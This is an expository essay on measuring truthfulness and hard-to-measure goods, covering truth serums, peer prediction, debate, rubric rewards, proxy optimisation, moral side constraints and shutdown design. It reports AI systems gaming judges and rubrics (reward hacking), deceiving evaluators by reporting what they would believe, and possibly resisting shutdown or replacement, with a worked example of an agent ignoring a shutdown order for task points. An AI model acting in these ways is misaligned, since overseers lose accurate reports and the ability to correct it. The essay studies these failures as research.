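### Answers out of reach and questions without answers

Some questions have answers that we cannot yet check. Only the witness knows whether she remembers the colour of the car. We cannot know the sea level in 2100 until then. A claim that a million lines of code contain no security flaw may be too complex for anyone to check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Neptune. Astronomers inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in 1846. The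 calculation was wrong by about one degree, but nobody could have shown that until Galle looked.

Other questions may have no true answer. If Broome is right that "better" is vague, there may be no true answer to whether Sartre's student should leave if he has a 60% chance of reaching Britain. The same may be true of "Is red wine better than white?" "Do you prefer red or white wine?", an example from *Collective Revelation*, is also subjective, but it has a true answer, which the person asked usually knows.

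To measure truth, we only have to sort answers into right and wrong, and the share of right answers is then on a ratio scale. Sorting is hard when a right answer exists but is difficult to find, and impossible in principle when there is no fact of the matter, because then no answer is right, whatever the evidence.

An answer is truthful if it reports what the speaker believes, even if it is wrong. (Friedl and colleagues call this honesty and use "truthful" for answers that are right.) An astronomer in 1800 who believed that no planet lay beyond Uranus, and said so, was truthful but wrong. People can be truthful even about a question that has no factual answer, by reporting their own opinion. Friedl and colleagues prove that a sufficiently capable agent with enough information to work out the answer is right whenever it reports its best guess, so truthfulness would often be enough to get right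 answers.

### Forecasts that resolve

If a forecast eventually resolves, we can reward truthfulness with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they state the probability they actually believe. The Brier score, for example, charges a penalty of (r − x)², where r is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the forecaster believes that the probability is q, the expected penalty is

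q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term depends on what the forecaster says, and it is zero only when r equals q. Someone who believes that rain is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%. Without the square, the penalty would be the distance between r and x. That rule would reward exaggeration, because the same person would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%.

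Proper scoring rules also reward knowledge. A forecaster who can truthfully say 90% expects a penalty of 0.09, while one who knows only enough to say 50% expects 0.25. But we can't calculate the penalty until we know the outcome. A forecaster asked about 2100 will probably not live to receive the score, and no later outcome will show what a witness remembers.

### Answers that are more common than predicted

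Other people's answers can take the place of the missing outcome. Simply rewarding agreement would fail, because people who suspected that they were in a minority would hide it. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, found a way to remove this bias. Everyone answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. In the simplest version, a person who gives answer k scores

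ln(x_k / y_k) − Σ_j x_j ln(x_j / p_j),

where x_j is the share who gave answer j, y_j is the geometric average of everyone's predictions for j, and p_j is this person's own prediction. The first part, the information score, is positive if an answer is more common than people predicted. The second part is a penalty for predicting badly, and it is zero for a perfect prediction. It works as a proper scoring rule because the results of the survey do become known.

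Suppose a company asks its staff whether they have ever padded an expense claim. They all know that padding is either common (40% have done it) or rare (10%), and at first they think both equally likely. Each person then treats their own conduct as evidence. Those who have padded a claim think there is an 80% chance that padding is common, so they predict that 34% will say yes. The others predict 22%. If padding is common and everyone is truthful, 40% say yes, but the geometric average of the predictions is 26.2%. "Yes" then has an information score of ln(40/26.2), or 0.42, while "no" has −0.20, although most people said no.

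Nobody knows in advance whether padding is common, so what matters is the information score each person expects if everyone else is truthful.

| | Expected score for "yes" | Expected score for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Has padded a claim | 0.17 | −0.12 |
| Has not | −0.33 | 0.02 |

Each group does best by telling the truth, but the proof requires strong assumptions. Prelec (2019), in *"Truth serum" mechanisms for survey research*, lists several, including that people share starting beliefs, update them correctly and care only about their score. The last assumption fails for an employee who fears dismissal. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that the predictions make it easy to check whether people share starting beliefs, but that no study has reported doing so.

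Truth-telling is also not the only stable outcome. Everyone could say no and predict that everyone else will too. Each answer is then exactly as common as predicted, so everyone scores zero. With the formula above, the average score when everyone is truthful is also zero, because the average information score always equals the average penalty. Giving the information score more weight makes truth-telling score higher on average than everyone saying no. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) restates Prelec's theorem that truth-telling gives the highest average information score. But if everyone swapped "yes" and "no" in both their answers and their predictions, they would score just as well, because the formula depends only on frequencies, not on what the words mean.

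Peer prediction is a related method that compares each person's answer with a randomly chosen peer's. It can work with as few as three people, but in its original form the organiser has to know their shared starting beliefs.

### Peer prediction for language models

Researchers who test these methods on language models use questions whose answers they know but keep out of training. We therefore have to extrapolate from their results to questions that nobody can answer.

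*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) rewards an answer for helping to predict what other models say. An answer A scores ln P(B | A) − ln P(B), where B is another model's answer to the same question and P is the probability assigned by a small language model, called the expert. If reading A raises the expert's probability for B from 20% to 50%, A scores ln 2.5, or about 0.92.

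Qiu and colleagues first trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones, with scores based on the predictions of an expert with only 135 million parameters. This recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training worked less well when a model with 7 billion parameters judged the answers directly. They suggest that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone and has to rely more on what it reads, so a misleading answer makes its predictions worse and gets a lower score.

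How well the method works depends heavily on the subject. Average scores correlated with accuracy at 0.80 across areas of mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models differ more in their starting beliefs outside science and mathematics. If so, the method is weakest in the subjects where answer keys are hardest to find. In one test with four models, deceptive answers scored higher than truthful ones once two of the models were deceptive, though a smaller expert did better.

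### Answers that fit together

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) uses only one model and no outside answers. The model labels thousands of claims as true or false, and a search algorithm changes the labels to increase a score. The score rises when the model can predict each label from all the others, and falls when labels contradict each other, such as when two different answers to the same sum are both labelled true. Without the penalty for contradictions, the algorithm could get a high score by labelling every claim true.

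Training on these labels worked as well as training on correct ones in tests of school mathematics and common misconceptions. In another test, the model identified which of two blog posts a man had written 80% of the time, compared with 60% for human annotators, so the method can bring out knowledge that the people supervising a model lack. But it can only bring out distinctions that the model already makes. When Wen and colleagues defined a good poem as one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing.

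The distinction that best fits the labels may also be the wrong one. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several methods of this kind on political statements. When they asked which statements were factually correct, nearly every method instead sorted them by whether they leaned left or right. The methods were also about as confident about political value judgements as about solutions to maths problems, so their confidence was not a useful sign of whether a question might have no answer.

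The models in these tests were small and are now old, and newer ones may represent truth more clearly. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) shows that such methods succeed when the model's original training already gives it a good approximation of the correct answers. The rule against contradictions cannot correct a model that starts out mostly wrong, because a model that always calls the worse of two answers better is still consistent.

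### Debate before a weaker judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that two AI systems should argue for opposing answers while a person or a weaker system decides which is right. The winner gets the reward. This kind of debate should favour the truth if it is easier to expose a lie than to defend one, because the judge then has to follow only the disputed step of the argument.

Results with human judges are modest. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known scientific developments, such as mirror life. After reading a debate, people chose the correct one of two statements 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%. A single AI adviser arguing for one side did not help; accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve. With only about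 a hundred people in each experiment, the final 9-point gap between the two groups could be due to chance.

Debaters can also exploit a judge's weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), one debater in each debate exploited a cognitive bias, and judges sided with that debater in 121 of 196 cases. Judges who noticed the manipulation sided with that debater about as often as judges who didn't. Judges who looked for inconsistencies in the arguments did better, but there were only eight of them.

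AI judges also benefit from criticism only under certain conditions. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one model solve programming and logic problems, a second criticise the solution, and a third, weaker model judge it. This improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five combinations of models they tried. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added no measurable benefit.

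*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used debate to train a model to solve maths problems. The model earned a reward whenever a weaker model judged its answer correct. Without a critic to address the judge, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, because the model was learning to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level for much longer. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The critic's remarks had to be limited to 150 words because, in early experiments without a limit, the critic wrote at great length and persuaded the judge to reject almost every answer, right or wrong.

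### Written grading criteria

For questions such as "What should I do about this chest pain?", developers increasingly write a list of criteria, called a rubric. A model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share met. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that an ordinary answer key is a rubric with a single criterion. Models can also write the criteria. *Compute as Teacher* (2025) found that on two of three models, model-written criteria worked about as well as those written by physicians.

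Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical questions using rubric scores as the reward. Three leading models then compared its new answers with its answers from before training. They rated the new answers higher on 85.8% of questions when judging by the rubric, but rated the old answers higher on 78.4% when judging overall quality without it. The new answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

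About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a warning, and under 9% to things like avoiding errors. A model can therefore gain points by adding material, and loses few points if some of it is false. Better rubrics could correct part of this imbalance, but listing the facts a good answer contains is much easier than listing every false thing a bad one might say.

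### Reporting what the evaluator would believe

All these methods reward something that usually accompanies truth, such as agreement, consistency or persuasiveness. A system that reports what it predicts its evaluators would believe can therefore receive as much reward as one that reports what it knows. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains that researchers call the first system a human simulator and the second a direct translator.

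Suppose engineers train a system on 1,000 questions about whether a piece of code is correct, and they grade every answer correctly. A direct translator that knows the answers scores 1,000 points, and so does a human simulator. Then suppose the engineers always miss one kind of subtle bug, which appears in 50 of the questions. The engineers mark the translator wrong each time it reports the bug, so it scores 950, while the simulator still scores 1,000.

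Friedl and colleagues prove both results in general. If evaluators make mistakes that a system can learn to predict, the best-scoring system is always a simulator. If evaluators make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator, because it behaves just like a truthful system during training. Under these conditions, no training method based only on behaviour can guarantee a truthful system.

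The theorem does not establish how often training produces a simulator. It also assumes that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables. An AI system with very different concepts might have no belief that corresponds to the question, in which case it is unclear what a truthful answer would be.

Comparing several systems does not remove the difficulty. If they have all learned the same popular misconception, each one's answer may help predict the others'. If they all report what a typical human evaluator would believe, their answers will be consistent with one another and will convince a human judge. A debater could object, but gains nothing if the judge cannot follow the objection.

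### Ways to tell the two apart

Occasional checks work well when any answer could be checked with enough effort. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, consider students who grade one another's work. A teaching assistant also marks a random sample, and students earn a reward for agreeing with the assistant on those pieces and a fixed reward for the rest. This gives stronger guarantees of careful, truthful grading than a large class of peer-prediction methods, and needs fewer checks. A developer could similarly pick one AI answer in a hundred at random and take a month to verify it. But if a system can recognise questions that nobody could ever check, it could answer those the way it predicts its evaluators would and be truthful only on the rest.

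*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training a model with evaluators of widely varying quality, telling it how good each one is, and then asking it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. A model that simulates its evaluator would have to change its answers as the evaluators improved, so it might learn that better evaluators come closer to the truth. The developers would still have to trust the model to extrapolate beyond the best evaluator they could provide.

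A system's other behaviour is further evidence of whether it says what it believes. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred what models believed about each case from many different responses. For the best models, a single stated probability was over 90% as good at predicting the other responses as the full inferred belief. These models' statements therefore mostly match whatever guides their other answers, and we can check this without knowing the truth. However, a system that simulated its evaluators in everything it did would also pass this check.

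Researchers can also examine a system's internal workings, which the impossibility theorem does not cover. Some of the methods that Canavan and colleagues tested did this, but they too mostly picked out political leaning instead of accuracy. That is a weakness of current tools, and better ones might distinguish a translator from a simulator.

When a question has an answer, the truth is only hard to measure, and a telescope, a long wait or an expensive audit may settle it. Graded behaviour alone cannot guarantee, even in principle, that a system is truthful about matters its evaluators cannot check, though evidence from inside the system might reveal whether it is. When a question has no factual answer, we can measure only what people or systems believe about it, and even strong agreement or consistency does not make their answer true.

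## Whether more capable AI will make the hard-to-measure measurable

More capable AI could help us measure goods that now take too long or cost too much to measure. It could also get much better at raising the scores we already use. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) argues that machine learning will, by default, favour goals that are easy to measure.

### Christiano's argument and its critics

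Suppose you want Bob to vote for Alice. You can try many messages and keep the ones that persuade people like Bob, because you soon find out which do. But if you want to help Bob work out whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, you can't quickly check whether you have succeeded, so you have to understand why your advice is good. Christiano lists similar pairs of goals, such as reducing reported crime and actually preventing crime. The measurable goal in each pair is already easier to pursue, and machine learning widens the gap because it can search a huge number of strategies for ones that improve the measured result.

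Christiano expected people to cope for a while by improving the measures and banning the worst abuses, until the systems became too complex for people to correct. For example, if a city judges its police by complaints and by how safe citizens say they feel, an automated force might hide its failures and suppress complaints. He did not think such a failure was the most likely outcome, and said people would probably solve enough of the problem to avoid catastrophe.

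Critics cite the mathematician George Dantzig, who invented a powerful method of optimisation in the late 1940s and later used it to plan his own diet. The computer recommended 500 gallons of vinegar and, when he removed vinegar from the list of foods, 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts he went back to eating sensibly. People usually notice when a new tool solves the wrong problem, and perhaps they will with AI too. But Dantzig could check each diet before he ate it. A system that chooses what millions of people see online acts before anyone has checked its choices, and its mistakes may be harder to spot.

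*Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) gives five possible reasons why people might be unable to stop using such systems once they saw the harm. Anyone who stops may lose out to competitors. For instance, a police chief who gives up a biased prediction program may see reported crime rise and lose the job. Companies that profit may block regulation. People may honestly disagree about whether anything is wrong. Society may no longer be able to function without the systems. The systems may also resist being replaced.

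Better measurement would mainly help with honest disagreement. If every published figure is improving, people who think life is getting worse have no figure to cite. A good measure of what they have lost would give them one. It would not help the police chief, who may already know what is wrong.

### What a better measurer would change

One reason for optimism is that AI could make measurement cheaper. If a trained interviewer costs £100 per conversation, interviewing 10,000 people once a year for twenty years would cost £20 million. At £1 per conversation, an AI interviewer would do it for £200,000, and could ask each person about their previous year's answers. Language models can also judge free text, such as the messages in online policy discussions. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) expect AI to assess complex outcomes that used to be too expensive to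 assess.

AI would help less with delay. It could track people for decades and predict late results from early ones, but we would still have to wait to find out whether the predictions were right. AI would improve access to evidence that exists but that nobody has had time to read. It might detect that a town's election results look invented, but it could not recount ballots that officials had burned. It could also make cheating harder by writing new exam questions for every sitting, though pupils and teachers could use AI to cheat.

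The reasons for thinking a good unmeasurable in principle are less sensitive to how clever the measurer is.

| Reason | What a very capable measurer could do | What would stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| The attribute has no quantitative structure | Test for structure with far more comparisons | If there is none, there is no interval scale |
| Some options are unranked | Find any facts that would rank them | If no fact ranks them, the gaps remain |
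| The evidence is of the wrong kind | Combine self-reports with records and other people's accounts | Some questions of worth may have no evidence that bears on them |
| Scoring changes the good | Observe without showing anyone a score | A friend who secretly keeps a tally is still a worse friend |
| The good is a status | Find more violations | Nobody has more of the status than anyone else |

AI could still show that a good we had classed as unmeasurable in principle is only hard to measure. Von Kries thought comparing increments of sensation made no sense, but later experiments gave the comparison a meaning for loudness. An AI system might find a similar test for pain, but it would be discovering a structure that pain already had.

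### Why a reward model always returns a number

Developers already use a learned measuring instrument, the reward model. A typical one is a neural network that converts text into a long list of numbers, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score. It will score any text, including a proof, a shopping list or a description of somebody's dignity, and it has no way to indicate that a thing has no amount.

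Training fits the model's weights to people's choices. If answer A scores d higher than answer B, the model predicts that a rater will prefer A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)). So if three in four raters prefer A, its score should be about 1.1 (ln 3) higher than B's.

Suppose that raters compare three answers and prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each time by 2 to 1. No scores can reproduce these choices. The best-fitting scores are all equal, which wrongly predicts an even split in every comparison. Anyone who saw only the scores would conclude that the answers were equally good. They would have to look at the raters' choices to discover that no single scale fits them.

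Even when a reward model fits raters' choices well, its score measures only how they are likely to choose. If raters reliably prefer stories in which nurses knock before entering a patient's room, the model can learn to predict that preference, and the prediction may be useful. But a score of 4 for one story and 2 for another does not mean that the first patient has twice as much dignity as the second, or any more at all.

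Researchers seldom discuss this. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They judged that 79% neither defined nor described values, 90% treated values as measurable, and 82% used preferences in place of values. These percentages are higher than they would be across the field, because the team found the papers through citations of four well-known works, most of them about training on human preferences. The readers agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values.

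### AI judgement where no metric exists

AI needs good judgement to measure goods that have no accepted metric. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research, whose worth may depend on what future AI systems are like. A language model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

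Researchers agreed with one another on only 53% of comparisons before the discussion. After it, agreement was 68% among judgements they felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues then kept the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that human researchers would match the labels for these pairs 77% of the time.

The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs of proposals. Guessing would match 50%, and the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so this result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so strong general ability did not guarantee agreement with the researchers.

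This is weaker evidence about judgement than it seems, because the answer key consists of human preferences and nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. A model that recognised a good idea the researchers had underrated would lose a point for it. One reader of *TASTE* also estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models did little reasoning and could not search the web.

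A newer test gives the opposite result. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models design experiments and interpret the results. Each model proposed experiments on eight AI research tasks, and a separate AI agent coded and ran them. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each task set the standard.

The experts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Opus 5.5, to reach the same result (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Opus 5.5 also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt. Scoring was based on how well the finished work performed, so a model could beat the experts by getting something right that they had got wrong.

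Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks that are easy to verify and give quick feedback. The two tests therefore fit Christiano's argument, since models beat experts where experiments quickly produce a score and trail them where only judgement is available. But other differences between the tests might explain the results. In TasteVal a model could learn from each experiment and had up to 120 hours, while in TASTE it read two proposals and gave an answer.

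Even in TasteVal, the rate of progress depends on how it is measured. The best models' advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025 if measured by computing time saved. If measured by the quality of their final results relative to the experts', it has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration.

### Whether a better proxy is safe to maximise

Once an AI judge exists, developers can train other systems to score highly with it, which puts the judge under pressure it did not face when researchers tested its accuracy. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had the impression that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted (*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026). This is one person's experience, but it resembles what happened when models trained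 on medical rubrics wrote longer and less accurate answers.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that maximising an incomplete proxy drives every attribute it omits to its minimum. Neth asks when this makes things worse than doing nothing in *Against Proxy Optimization*, and proposes a condition called Actual Balance. The condition holds if some good that the proxy omits is currently above its minimum, and every achievable world with that good at its minimum is worse than the present one.

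Neth gives an example with happiness and beauty, which we can extend to a third good, friendship. Suppose welfare is the sum of the three amounts, x, y and z, and none can fall below 0. The resources needed are 2^x + 2^y + 2^z, so each extra unit of a good costs twice as much as the one before it. With 24 units of resources, maximising different proxies gives these results:

| What the proxy includes | Happiness | Beauty | Friendship | Welfare |
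|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Present state) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Happiness | 4.46 | 0 | 0 | 4.46 |
| Happiness and beauty | 3.52 | 3.52 | 0 | 7.05 |
| All three | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Learning to measure beauty prevents most of the damage, but people still end up worse off than before, because the optimiser uses up friendship to produce more happiness and beauty. If they had started with 2 units of each good, for a total of 6, maximising happiness and beauty would have left them better off. A better proxy can therefore be safe even if it is incomplete, but only if the goods it omits matter little enough compared with what people gain.

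Actual Balance requires only an ordering of possible worlds, which can leave some pairs of worlds unranked. Someone who denies that value comes in amounts can therefore still accept Neth's argument. But the argument does not establish how soon the harm begins, because it concerns only the eventual result of optimisation.

Neth considers three remedies. We could keep changing the proxy to include whatever currently matters most, but choosing correctly would require measuring the things the proxy replaced. We could use many proxies at once, but they might all omit the same good. The most promising remedy is to stop optimising when life starts getting worse. This requires only an ordinal judgement of whether life is better or worse than before, and a capable AI observer might help us make it sooner. But some harms take years to appear, a decline may have other causes, and an AI system might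 resist being switched off.

### Richer models of value

Edelman and colleagues think the problem starts with how we represent values. A record of preferences shows that someone chose a career over a relationship, but not whether ambition or social pressure led to the choice. A written instruction such as "be helpful" does not settle whether to give a student the answers to a take-home exam. They propose "thick" models of value, which would also record what people's values are for and how those values support one another.

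One method uses a chatbot to interview people about hard cases, such as how an AI assistant should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The chatbot asks what people would consider in choosing an answer, rather than which answer they prefer. Someone who began by quoting the Bible might go on to say that the girl should have a chance to talk to a mentor she trusts. Participants then judge whether a person who moved from one such value to another would become wiser, and an algorithm combines these judgements to find the values the group considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair.

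The interviews don't put a number on anyone's values, and they preserve reasons that a preference score would lose. But combining the judgements is still a form of measurement, because it produces at least a partial ranking from evidence about what people consider wise. The 89% figure shows that people accepted the process, but they could still be wrong about which values are wiser.

Measurement is harder to avoid once money is involved. Edelman and colleagues suggest that AI intermediaries could pay companies for their "measured contribution" to customers' flourishing. If an intermediary pays a gym for its members' vitality instead of their subscriptions, somebody has to put a price on vitality, and the gym then profits from whatever raises that price. Edelman and colleagues leave open how to measure such benefits in a way that resists manipulation.

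An assistant could use a richer model without scoring anyone. If a user asks for help with healthy living, the assistant could ask whether they care about living longer or enjoying exercise, and plan accordingly. But its developers would still need a way to tell whether it was helping. One open question Edelman and colleagues list is how to distinguish real help with a moral decision from subtle manipulation. This is close to the difference between helping Bob decide how to vote and persuading him to vote for Alice.

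## Constraints and decisions reserved for people

We can forbid some ways of treating people without measuring dignity. A nursing home can ban staff from leaving residents undressed in front of visitors without deciding how many saved minutes a resident's dignity is worth. Judging whether an act breaks the ban can be hard, but it is a yes-or-no judgement that doesn't require the common scale needed to weigh dignity against time.

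### One violation to prevent five

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick called a limit of this kind a side constraint and contrasted it with the goal of minimising the total number of violations. Suppose a mob will kill five innocent people unless the police hang a sixth, whom the mob wrongly blames for a crime. Police who aim to minimise the killing of innocent people should hang the sixth person, but police who accept a side constraint against such killings should not, because the constraint limits what they may do themselves. Tarsney uses the same difference as a test in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, where a theory contains a constraint against an act if it forbids doing the act once to prevent several later acts of the same kind.

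This is puzzling, because if killing innocent people is so terrible, one killing seems better than five. Nozick replied that the six are separate people, not parts of a larger being that could lose one part and keep the other five, so hanging one uses that person for the benefit of the rest. But the five also have separate lives, which they lose if the police do nothing.

The philosopher Frances Kamm gives an answer based on status. If morality allowed the police to hang one person to save five, then everyone, including the five, would be someone whom others may sacrifice. A mob that kills five people wrongs them but does not change what others may do to them. Shelly Kagan objects that the permissive rule would give people a different status, as someone whom others must save even at great cost. Kamm's answer does not prove that being someone whom others may not sacrifice matters more, but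 if dignity is a status, as Bader argues, it explains why counting violations is the wrong approach, since five people together have no more dignity than one.

### Three ways to write a constraint down

Engineers and economists have three standard ways of adding a constraint to a calculation. Suppose a delivery company has a constraint against killing people and must choose between these plans for the day:

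| | Parcels delivered | Chance of killing someone |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the vans parked | 0 | 0 |
| Drive slowly | 900 | 1 in 10 million |
| Drive fast | 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |

The company could maximise deliveries subject to a limit on the risk it may take. If the limit is zero, the vans stay parked. If it is 1 in 2 million, they drive slowly, but someone has to justify that figure. The method also fails when every option breaks the limit. If a van's brakes fail and it may hit somebody whichever way it turns, the driver cannot use the limit to work out which way is least bad.

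Lexical priority would deal with the brakes, because it ranks options by the chance of killing someone and uses parcels only to break ties. Debreu's proof shows that no single number can represent such a ranking when the chances vary continuously. But lexical priority would also keep the vans parked every day, since driving always carries some risk. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) describes a similar result for Derek Parfit's suggestion that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for losing the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. If any chance of a new masterpiece outweighs any amount of poverty relief, all charitable money should go to training artists.

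The third method subtracts a large penalty for each death. With a penalty of 1 million parcels, driving fast scores 1,000 − 1, or 999, and driving slowly scores 899.9. With a penalty of 1 billion, driving fast scores 0 and driving slowly scores 800. This method gives sensible answers about small risks, but it treats a life as worth a fixed number of parcels, so with the larger penalty the company would accept a certain death for more than a billion extra parcels.

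We can avoid that problem by capping the value of everything else. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, saving lives is never worth more than 100 units, however many lives are saved, and killing an innocent person has a value of −1,000. An act that is certain to kill an innocent person is then never permissible, but an act with up to a 10% risk of doing so is permissible if it would save enough lives.

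The cap distorts other choices, however. Suppose saving n lives is worth 100n/(n + 10), which approaches 100 as n grows. Saving 990 people for certain is worth 99. A 98% chance of saving a million people is worth just under 98, so the rule ranks saving the 990 higher.

### Two skiers

Most people who accept a constraint would allow some risk of breaking it, since otherwise they could not drive. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raise a problem for any fixed threshold for that risk. In their example, two skiers are descending a mountain by different routes, and each is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can stop them only by shooting them. You believe you may shoot someone who is deliberately trying to kill, but never someone who is causing the danger by accident.

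Suppose you may shoot a skier if you are at least 95% certain that he is guilty. There are two skiers, and you are 96% certain of each one's guilt, independently. You may then shoot either skier, considered separately. But the chance that both are guilty is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92%, so you may not shoot both.

If each shot is a separate act that should meet the threshold separately, then the number of bullets matters, which is hard to believe. You could be allowed to shoot both skiers with two bullets but forbidden to hit both with one, even if you had only one.

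In another reply, Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch apply the threshold separately to each person who might be wronged. Each skier's chance of being innocent is below the threshold, so you may shoot both. Huemer objects that this allows many risks just below the threshold while forbidding one just above it. You could shoot 1,000 people who each had a 4% chance of being innocent, killing about 40 innocent people, but you could not shoot one person with a 6% chance.

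Courts face the same difficulty. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. If courts convict only when they are 99% certain, 10,000 convictions will still include about 100 innocent people. Huemer points out that courts could never convict anyone if they demanded complete certainty.

Thresholds also seem arbitrary, but Tarsney argues that we can derive one in simple cases. Suppose you may have promised to help a friend paint her house, but you would rather watch a football match. Suppose also that keeping a promise is better than anything else, and breaking one is worse than anything else. If the chance that you promised is at least 50%, you should paint, because painting is at least as likely as the match to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some. Below 50%, this argument does not rule out the match. That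 threshold seems reasonable for a doubtful promise, but it is much too lenient for shooting a skier, because the argument would not forbid a shot with a 40% chance of killing an innocent person.

Every threshold brings back part of the measurement problem, because somebody has to estimate the probability that an act violates a person's status, even though the status itself has no degrees. Some philosophers try to avoid this by forbidding only intentional harm to innocent people, since a bomber pilot may know what he intends even if he doesn't know who is in the building. Huemer replies that people may be wrong about their own intentions, and that a person who intends to harm someone may still not know whether the target is innocent. Whether a constraint applies is usually only hard to measure, because better evidence would settle it, but someone may have to decide before that evidence is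 available, as when a skier is approaching the avalanche slope.

### A court that refused to weigh lives

In 2005 Germany passed a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked aircraft, as a last resort, if the hijackers meant to use it to kill people. The Federal Constitutional Court struck the provision down in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*. The judges held that shooting down an aircraft with innocent people on board would treat them as mere objects in an operation to save others.

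Defenders of the law argued that the passengers were doomed anyway. The court answered that the constitution protects life and dignity equally, however long a person has left to live. It also called the idea that passengers who board a plane consent to being shot down "an entirely preposterous fiction". The state had a duty to protect the people on the ground too, but only by means that the constitution allowed. This is a side constraint, a limit on how the state may carry out its duty to save lives.

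The court also had doubts about the evidence. A pilots' association told the judges that people could generally only guess at the hijackers' aims until the end, and a cabin crew union said the situation on board could change within seconds. If these doubts had been the only objection, cameras in the cockpit might have been enough to resolve them. But the judges' argument about dignity would apply even if the minister knew exactly what would happen.

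The court did allow lives to be weighed when an aircraft carries only attackers. It held that dignity does not forbid shooting down such an aircraft, because the attackers are responsible for the danger and can end it by turning back. The judges weighed the attackers' lives against those of the people on the ground and found the use of force proportionate. They still voided the whole provision, because the federal parliament had no power to pass it. The constraint therefore determines when officials may weigh lives, and applying it depends on finding out who is on board.

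### Limits for AI systems

AI developers face a simpler version of the problem when they want a system to stop on command. Benavoli and colleagues consider how to design an agent that does its tasks well, shuts down when told to, and neither prevents nor causes the instruction. Suppose the agent earns 100 points for obeying and up to 30 for each task. It will obey with three tasks left, since they are worth at most 90 points, but with four left it could earn up to 120 by ignoring the instruction. A larger reward for obeying only postpones the problem, because a long enough list of tasks will always be worth more.

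An infinite bonus for obedience also fails, because infinity plus 10 equals infinity plus 30, and an obedient agent would have no reason to do a task well. Benavoli and colleagues therefore give obedience lexical priority, so the agent considers the value of the tasks only when choosing among options that follow the instruction.

The value an agent places on shutting down also has to depend on whether the person wants it to shut down. An agent that always valued being off would try to get itself shut down, and one that always valued being on would resist. If a system learns from records of people's choices that omit whether they wanted a shutdown, it will learn to favor whichever option they chose more often. Benavoli and colleagues suggest building the dependence on people's wishes into the system and using their choices only to teach it how to do the tasks.

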